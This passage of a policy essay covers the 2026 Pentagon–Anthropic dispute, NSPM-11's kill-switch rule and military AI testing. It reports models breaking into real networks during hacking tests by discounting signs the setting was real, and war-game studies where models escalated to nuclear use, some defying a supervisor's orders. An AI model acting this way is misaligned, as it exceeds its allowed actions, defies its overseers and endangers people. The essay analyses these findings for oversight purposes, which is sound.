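The difference in wording explains only part of the split. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but the two courts disagree about why the government acted. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin held that it wanted to make an example of a critic. Hegseth's offer on 24 February to take no action if Anthropic signed supports the majority's view. But Michael's memo lists the company's statements to the press among the factors that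 raised the risk, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's technical control over Claude. Under Secretary Michael told Lin's court on 17 March that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped the claim and wrote only about updates. Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down an installed model went unanswered. Its engineers also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and have to train a new model to replace the old one. Lin saw no difference here between Anthropic and other suppliers, any of whom could hide something harmful in an update. The majority saw the updates as the problem, because the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

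Hegseth's 30-day policy makes this worry more serious, because replacing models faster means the department has to trust a supplier's training more often and has less time to check the result. This is true of every company that sells it a model. The department and its cloud providers do test each new Claude model before approving it, so a changed model would have to get past those tests.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, having reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless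 the court grants a rehearing, the section 4713 designation stays in force and the section 3252 designation remains void.

### Classified work leaves, and the NSA keeps Mythos

The Pentagon began moving classified work off Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of it had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported Michael's view that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. The department has not published a comparison that would let anyone check this.

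The move took a little over six months, which gives some idea of Anthropic's power, since a sole supplier on a classified network can cause trouble for about as long as it takes to replace. Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake even without a dispute, because any supplier might fall behind.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, did the opposite and began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites. NASA did too, and Amodei discussed further cooperation at the White House on 17 April. The NSA was still using Mythos in June, Breaking Defense reported, but it lost part of its access under an export directive later that month.

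Lin took these dealings as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, and noted that the government had not explained them. One possible explanation is that an agency may distrust a supplier but accept the risk when no one else can offer the same ability, especially for finding software flaws, where a mistake does not kill anyone. But that would mean officials can weigh the risk one use at a time, which the D.C. Circuit had excused Hegseth from doing when it accepted his choice of "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into each use of Claude.

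### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The contracts those suppliers signed are only partly public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments. The government blacked out much of the text.

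All four companies agreed to the terms Biddle describes. Each would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and exchange data with the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Anthropic also signed these terms, so its later refusal was not a refusal to do military work.

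The companies took different positions on the "all lawful uses" clause. The Pentagon made it a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and Google, OpenAI and xAI probably accepted something close to it, since their models are on the portal. Their terms for classified networks are harder to compare because, by September 2026, the government had released a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment but no equivalent for Google or xAI.

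OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the department was "safety theater". He runs a rival company and was writing on the day of the break, so he was not a neutral judge. If OpenAI relies on such a layer, it has chosen a kind of limit that an "any lawful use" clause does not remove. A technical safeguard can stop a prohibited use even if nobody reports it, but only while the safeguard works and the operator keeps it running.

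Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### NSPM-11 and the "kill switch"

Trump signed NSPM-11 while both lawsuits were under way. It bars vendors from disabling, altering or preventing the use of fielded systems without federal approval, and from having even "the capability" to do so. Agencies may enforce this rule through "contractual clauses or other means", according to the White House. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, sums up the rule as a ban on "kill switches".

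The rule is easier or harder to meet depending on who holds the model's weights. On the evidence before Lin, Claude Gov already met the part about shutting a system off. A company that hosts its own model can promise not to switch it off, but it would still be able to. Read strictly, the rule is therefore harder to meet for hosted services such as Gemini on GenAI.mil than for Claude Gov, the installed model that started the dispute.

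The approval rule would not cover refusals trained into a model before delivery, because they do not change a fielded system. Officials could still argue that such refusals prevent use. The testing that Trump also requires is a more practical solution, since an agency that finds the refusals before buying the model can reject it.

An agency that ends a contract as a penalty under the memorandum does so by "termination for default or for convenience", as quoted by Breaking Defense. Default means that the company broke the contract and may owe damages. If the government simply no longer wants the work, it can terminate for convenience and pay for what has been done. The threat of termination may deter a supplier, but carrying it out after a model has failed in the middle of an operation doesn't help that operation.

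Breaking Defense pointed to the NSA's use of Mythos as the obvious candidate for the memorandum's one-year waiver. So even under a policy written against supplier limits, the maker of a sufficiently useful model can get more time.

With suppliers' restrictions gone, the remaining limits are the law and the government's own policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, doubts that these are enough. It writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

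### Who should decide

One argument for letting the government set the limits is accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money and courts can hear complaints, but the public does not elect a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Some commentators go further and compare frontier models to nuclear weapons, which no government would leave under private control.

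Anthropic's supporters can reply that declining to sell a product for one purpose doesn't amount to commanding an army, since the government can buy from someone else, as it did. An "any lawful use" clause also gives the decision to the executive branch rather than to voters. The executive branch interprets the law and often acts in secret, and Congress has passed few rules about AI. This reply is weakest where the military has only one supplier, because that supplier's refusal works as a veto until a replacement arrives. Having several suppliers largely removes that problem, and both Hegseth and Michael want several.

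The argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows how its models behave. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Language models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and this is more dangerous when they work with little supervision. A supplier can therefore refuse some uses, just as a tyre maker can refuse to certify a car tyre for an aircraft even if the airline wants it. If a company sold a model for a task it expected the model to fail at, it would share the blame for any resulting deaths.

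The government also has a good answer to the argument from reliability. The Pentagon tests models itself, and it knows things about the mission that suppliers don't, including how bad the alternatives are. A system that makes mistakes may still be better than an exhausted crew or an undefended base. On this view, the supplier should disclose the faults and let the customer decide. The argument also supports the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on mass surveillance, because a model could carry out mass surveillance very reliably, and that would make the surveillance worse. Anthropic has a technical worry about collecting too much, but it has also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Its case on surveillance depends largely on the freedom to decline work it thinks is wrong.

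Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. They disagree about what the government may do after a company refuses. The government argues that excluding Claude from its own contracts achieves little if Claude comes back in through a contractor's software, so the exclusion has to cover subcontractors. Henderson objects that the next supplier must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. That risk gives companies a reason not to warn the Pentagon about weaknesses in their models, and the Pentagon needs those warnings if it is to field new models within 30 days.

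## How speed is weighed against safety testing

In the January memo published by the Department of War, Hegseth puts speed first because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned model might refuse a lawful order, finish a task by means nobody wanted, or report work it has not done. Hegseth does not estimate either risk. He also does not distinguish between uses, although his seven projects range from office paperwork to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

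Hegseth's instruction on testing is ambiguous. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he orders the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". Test and evaluation means checking that a system works, is secure and behaves as intended, before and after forces start using it. Read literally, the order is to remove whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of test sites. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. On either reading, testing has to take less time, and Hegseth wants officials to treat trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

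### What NSPM-11 requires

Five months later, Trump set a standard in NSPM-11 that is hard to reconcile with haste. National security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must test it rigorously. The text defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that keeps performing when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

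Reliability, robustness and controllability are not equally easy to test. Once someone has decided which task and conditions matter, a tester can measure reliability by giving a model many examples of the task and counting the failures. Robustness includes performance outside the conditions a system was built for, so no list of tests can cover it completely. Controllability depends mostly on what surrounds the model, such as records of its actions, people who read them and a way to stop it.

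Steerability is the hardest property to verify because nobody can yet read a model's internal behaviour with confidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no comparable measurement that experts on all sides would accept. The paper is about treaties, but a buyer who wants proof that a model is steerable has the same problem.

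The Council on Foreign Relations reads the standard as requiring agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off when something goes wrong. It adds that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Trump discarded the several layers of review before deployment that Biden's memorandum had required. The agencies therefore have a demanding standard to meet but fewer fixed steps for meeting it, which makes the methods they were supposed to write in 2026 more important.

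| Due in 2026 | Task | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of defense |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Draw up a roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget office |
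| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of defense, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The same officials, with the NSA director |

The Pentagon had not published a new version of Directive 3000.09 by early December, three months after the deadline. The other tasks are harder to follow from outside. The test methods go first to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, and agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate", so agencies could have met the deadline for this task without any public sign. The test range appears in the memorandum only as an item to include in the roadmap, and it depends on funding from Congress.

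### The checks a model can face

A model can go through five kinds of checks between a developer's laboratory and a military user. They catch different faults, and the Pentagon controls only some of them.

| Check | What it can catch | How long it takes | Can the Pentagon waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Dangerous abilities, deception, weak safeguards | The company decides | The Pentagon does not control it |
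| Government tests before release | Risks to national security | Under an unpublished framework | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Security approval | Insecure networks, data leaks, poor access control | Often three to six months | In part |
| Operational testing | Failure at a given task with real users and data | Depends on the task | Often, except where a statute requires it |
| Monitoring in use | Faults and misuse that appear later | As long as the system runs | Usually |

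A developer knows its model best and can test it throughout training, but rarely knows the mission. It may also test mostly the public version, while the military receives one with looser restrictions.

The government's main tester of commercial models is a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has the expertise to test for abilities that matter to national security, but its independence is in doubt. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic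 to withhold new models from British testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Security approval, which took months for ChatGPT, mainly covers network security. Reviewers check who can log in, where data goes and whether an intruder could get through. A model can pass these checks and still give wrong answers, for example about a bridge's load limit.

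Operational testing would catch a wrong answer, because the people who will use a system try it on their own task, with their own data and under realistic pressure. It is the check most specific to military use and the hardest to fit into 30 days, because each task needs its own test. Good results in drafting contracts are little evidence that a system can plan an air defence. Monitoring picks up what the tests missed. On a classified network the supplier may be unable to see prompts, as with Claude Gov, so the Pentagon has to do the monitoring itself.

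Under Secretary Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive more of the items on this list than it first appears. It cannot waive the statutes that require a major weapon programme to complete operational testing before full production and require agencies to secure their networks. But a licence for a commercial model is not normally a major weapon programme, and much of the security approval procedure is the department's own policy.

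Trump's requirement for rigorous testing comes from NSPM-11, which is a presidential memorandum and not a statute. The board presumably cannot waive it altogether, because the board's authority comes from Hegseth, who cannot waive an order from the president. But the board could still waive departmental rules that determine what "rigorous" means in practice.

### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the services' own testers and reports its findings to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their test organisations, so testing continued, but the office that can tell a service its test was too easy became smaller. Two months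 later, the department signed its first contracts with all four frontier AI companies.

The department also has few specialists in trustworthy AI, which it calls Responsible AI. Its Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The division had authority to employ ten people and had filled three of the posts by February.

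*Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports more of GAO's findings. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Twenty-nine of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, one from each of ten services, agencies and commands. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

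Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and GAO says that ten out of 378 cannot show how common these problems are. The six teams that found risks may have had the best testers. The three teams that did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because the case for moving fast depends on catching faults during use.

Two survey comments bear directly on frontier models. A Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The department therefore has fewer tools for checking models on the systems where a mistake could do the most harm, and it often cannot examine how a supplier built a model.

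GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations. It had done neither by 22 October, GAO told NPR.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The Department of War's strictest rules on testing AI are in Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. When the department announced the current version in January 2023, it said the directive aimed to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

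DefenseScoop (2023) reported that weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic operational tests. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces field it. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, a system must be tested again if a change such as machine learning alters how it operates.

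The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

Trump's order to update the directive gives little indication of how it will change. The revision must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and the department must review the text every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for clearer definitions instead of a new system. The article describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the scattered tanks are still the "specific target group" that the commander selected, so it is unclear whether a semi-autonomous swarm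 may hunt them one by one.

The more important gap for frontier models is that, under the usual reading, the directive does not require senior approval for a model that recommends targets to an officer, because the model is not itself a weapon. The directive's testing rules probably do not apply either. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. If the revision leaves these systems out, a drone's aiming software will face stricter tests than the model that proposed the target.

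The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth proposed the command on 30 September and that an internal memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines for setting it up. The command is due to start work by October 2027. Unless the department issues a new directive before then, the command will start under rules the department wrote before it had any frontier models on its networks.

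### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

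The people who set up the tests are partly to blame. A model told to attack a practice network was following instructions when it attacked, and it could not have known about the setup mistake in advance. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases.

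This kind of fault matters to armed forces because they rehearse constantly, often on the same equipment they fight with. A model that mistakes a real network for an exercise could do serious harm while following its instructions. An ordinary security approval would not reveal the fault, since nothing is wrong with the network. Testers would have to give the model conflicting signs about whether a situation is real and see what it does. Four incidents alone do not give a failure rate, which also depends on how many similar tests ended without trouble.

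In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in early August that the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures and that lawmakers had criticized its "ad-hoc" strategy.

### Models in simulated crises

Other research puts language models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, is the most detailed recent study. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

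On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as verbal descriptions without numbers. Payne also built in accidents by giving the program a small probability of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

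| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini reached it once, deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

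News reports disagree about what the study's best-known figure measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, while King's College London wrote of threats in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games. Axios may still be right, since the rates in the table are consistent with at least one tactical strike in almost every game.

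Payne's most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 was more willing to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline. Without a time limit, it crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games and lost every game. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Tests without a time limit would have made it look cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. He concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

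Earlier experiments had similar results. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. Payne's tournament had no human players, but he cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

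These studies don't show that a model on GenAI.mil is likely to start a war. The models in Payne's games played rulers in a contest with a winner, and Payne had given the rulers personalities, one of them fond of risk. That is quite different from a staff officer asking a model for three options and their drawbacks. Better models than all three were also available by the end of 2026. But the studies do give a reason to test advice about escalation separately, because a model may do well on ordinary staff work and still tend to favour force in a crisis. A planner who gets such advice from the same model every day might stop noticing that tendency.

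### Maven and the Minab school strike

The war with Iran is the only large test so far of a frontier model in targeting. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That figure shows how much checking the force had to do in a day, but not how long anyone spent on a single decision, because many teams work at once.

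A strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Claude's role in the strike, if any, is also unknown, though Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. No public evidence shows that an AI system proposed the school as a target, or that an officer approved it because of what a system displayed.

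If old intelligence was the cause, no test of the model alone would have prevented the strike. A program can rank targets perfectly and still include a school if its database misidentifies the building. Operational testing could catch this if testers deliberately entered outdated records and watched whether users noticed. If people ignored warnings, as alleged, the remedy is better training and a change in the pace commanders demand. All three alleged causes could have contributed to the strike.

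### When waiting is the greater risk

Hegseth's argument for speed does not depend on believing that models are safe, because old models also have faults and delay keeps them in use. If a supplier has corrected a security flaw or a tendency to invent sources, each extra month of review leaves people who have only the old version with that problem for another month.

Hegseth assumes that newer models are also more reliable, writing that models become "smarter and more robust every day". They are plainly getting smarter, but it is less certain that they are getting more robust. Xu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning did not reduce dangerous choices, and the models that entered real systems in the summer were among their makers' most capable.

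Advocates of speed can also argue that using a model exposes faults that laboratory testing would miss. Hegseth wants to put tools "in operators' hands", collect feedback within days and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. With 1.7 million people trying a portal, someone will soon ask a question that no tester thought of. This is a good argument where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as a badly written memo. It is much weaker for targeting, where people may first learn of a fault after a building has been destroyed. Finding faults through use also requires someone to collect the reports, and GAO's survey suggests that some projects have no plan for that.

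Competition with rivals is another argument for speed. Trump writes in NSPM-11 that competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If an opponent can find and strike targets twice as fast, a force that is still testing may lose people who would otherwise have lived. How much haste this justifies depends on the task. China gains almost nothing if the Navy's recruiters wait three months for a better chatbot, but it might gain a good deal if American cyber defenders wait that long for better tools.

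### Why one fault can be everywhere at once

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, takes the opposite view to Hegseth. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said, as quoted by the news aggregator Puresource News.

The main reason to test a model before fielding it is that its errors repeat wherever it is used. If one analyst misreads a kind of vehicle, a colleague will probably read it correctly. When both rely on the same model, both get the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. An enemy who discovers the error can exploit it against every unit that uses the model. Testing delays the department once, while an undetected fault may reach hundreds of thousands of people at the same time.

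Frequent updates make it harder to balance speed against safety testing. New training can cause a model to lose an ability or gain a fault, so earlier test results do not carry over to a new version. If testing takes three months and a new version arrives every month, each version will be out of use before its tests are finished. Lengthening the delay would not solve this. The practical remedy is a fixed set of automated tests for each important task, which the department can run on every new version within days, with slower trials for uses that could kill someone. NSPM-11's standard methods and test range could meet this need, if they exist.

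Speed and safety testing also conflict less than Hegseth suggests. According to GAO, the department's 2022 strategy argued that trustworthy systems speed up adoption because people hesitate to use what they do not trust. A commander who has seen a model's test results for a task knows when to rely on the model and when to check it. Without those results, some commanders will ignore a good model and others will trust a bad one.

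Hegseth's rule is therefore reasonable for office work, which makes up most of the use so far, but the evidence for it is weak in targeting, cyber operations and crisis advice. The January memo applies the rule to all of these uses.

### The Senate bill on models in use

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, an 18-page bill that focuses on what happens after the Pentagon has bought a model. Gillibrand said that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Banks is concerned about theft and sabotage by adversaries.

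The defense secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who has access to the model weights, and any break-in or suspected sabotage. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material. At least every 90 days, each company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

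The bill would fill a gap, because the Pentagon may currently learn of a model's misbehaviour from the news. The bill's reporting rules would probably cover incidents like those in the summer's cyber tests. They would also make it harder for a supplier to keep quiet about a weakness for fear of losing a contract.

But the senators rely on the companies to find faults and decide which are material. Vincent describes reporting requirements and voluntary guidance, but no tests by the Pentagon itself. Smaller suppliers would fall below the threshold. It is unclear whether the threshold would count a contract's ceiling or the money actually spent, which matters for the July 2025 contracts. If the department fielded each new model within 30 days, a supplier could replace its model twice between certifications.

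## Whether a frontier model is a weapon

Someone who calls a frontier model a weapon may mean that the state must have the final say over its use, even if the company that built it objects. They may instead mean that governments must limit its spread, or that a government can transfer it to allies under conditions, as it does with arms. People often switch between these claims, although each needs its own evidence.

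Older technologies show that any of these claims can hold without the others. A government can requisition lorries in wartime, but it does not restrict who may buy them in peacetime. American laboratories must register with the government to keep the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. This limits the spread of the bacteria but leaves most research decisions to the laboratories. Software companies routinely forbid customers to pass on even programs that nobody considers dangerous.

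Nuclear weapons fit only two of the claims. States keep control of them and try to stop their spread, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the nuclear powers from transferring them to anyone, including allies. Taken literally, the nuclear comparison is therefore an argument against sharing frontier models with allies.

Confusing the claims also leads to unfair accusations. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, spent years calling for more government oversight of frontier AI and then opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen suggested that people with Wiblin's views had changed sides. But a person can want safety rules for all AI developers and still believe the Pentagon has no right to punish one of them for refusing a contract term.

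### Chips for China and bombs for North Korea

The best-known comparison to weapons in 2026 was about chips. In January, the US was moving to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors, which train and run AI models. Dario Amodei told an interviewer in Davos, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

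The American Bazaar reported that Amodei put the US lead over China in making chips at many years. He said future models will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" that one government or another will control, and argued that selling the chips to China would give up the lead just before it matters most. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, he also worries about individuals. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and at present few people with the motive also have the skill, which a model could supply.

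Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, points out that North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and that in Amodei's analogy the chips are the bomb and the model is only their product. The second point matters more because a chip does nothing without software, and its buyer can use it to forecast the weather. Refusing to sell chips is closer to refusing to sell uranium enrichment machines, which also have a civilian use. That weaker comparison still supports Amodei's conclusion if the machines are hard to make and the buyer is a rival.

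Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons was about the spread of AI. A month later, he refused to give the Pentagon the final say over how it used Claude. The two positions are compatible, but the comparison made his refusal harder to defend, because no state lets a private company set conditions on the use of a nuclear weapon.

### Whether a state will leave such power in private hands

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, pressed this point within days of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* opens by arguing that international law is empty because nobody can enforce it on a strong state, and that outcomes depend on who can coerce whom. Nuclear weapons change who can be coerced, which in his view is why the US could bomb Iran and cannot bomb North Korea. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, he argues, a company that owns it and dictates terms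 to the military is building power that could rival the state's. He thinks a government would have good reason to destroy a private maker of nuclear weapons that behaved this way. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

He does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he grants that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful" as to rival the US military. His argument depends on a forecast he takes from Amodei. He also accepts that elected leaders should control the armed forces, but he treats that as a separate argument. His own argument is mainly a prediction about how states behave. It would hold for a dictatorship as well as a democracy, and it cannot be used to show that any particular demand from the state is lawful or wise.

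Readers interpreted it in opposite ways. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, read it as a case against rule by corporations and remarked that Congress was absent from the affair. That absence matters to the democratic argument, because if elections entitle the state to the last word, a statute would support its claim better than a deadline from the defense secretary.

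Noah Smith, an economics blogger, makes the general argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. Every state needs a monopoly on force, because a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. American law lets citizens own guns but not nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect frontier models to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so a company that demands full control of them is asking for something no state would grant. Smith agrees with Thompson even though he is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes the Trump administration's methods.

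In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison of frontier models to weapons. He concedes that a government would not accept a veto from the only company able to build nuclear weapons, and says that as defense secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms. But he argues that Anthropic had several competitors, and the government could make a voluntary contract with one of them. The Pentagon later moved its classified work to other models, which supports his argument.

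Competition does not answer Smith's fear of companies that outgrow the state, because several such companies would be, in his word, "warlords". Patel's better reply is that handing the technology to the government may be no safer, because a government already has a monopoly on violence and AI would add a workforce that never questions an order. Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year at early 2026 prices. If the price of a given ability keeps falling tenfold each year, as he assumes, the same processing would cost about $300 million a year two years later.

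Patel also compares AI to industrialisation, arguing that free societies managed it without giving the state the right to seize any factory. But in February 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production and turned the factories over to war work. In an emergency, the state can still direct a technology with thousands of civilian uses, and the owners' rights then depend on the law that authorises it. The case for state control is therefore strong for models that could defeat an army, and for wars in which the law gives the government such powers. The contract dispute of February 2026 involved neither.

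### Why the public may use one

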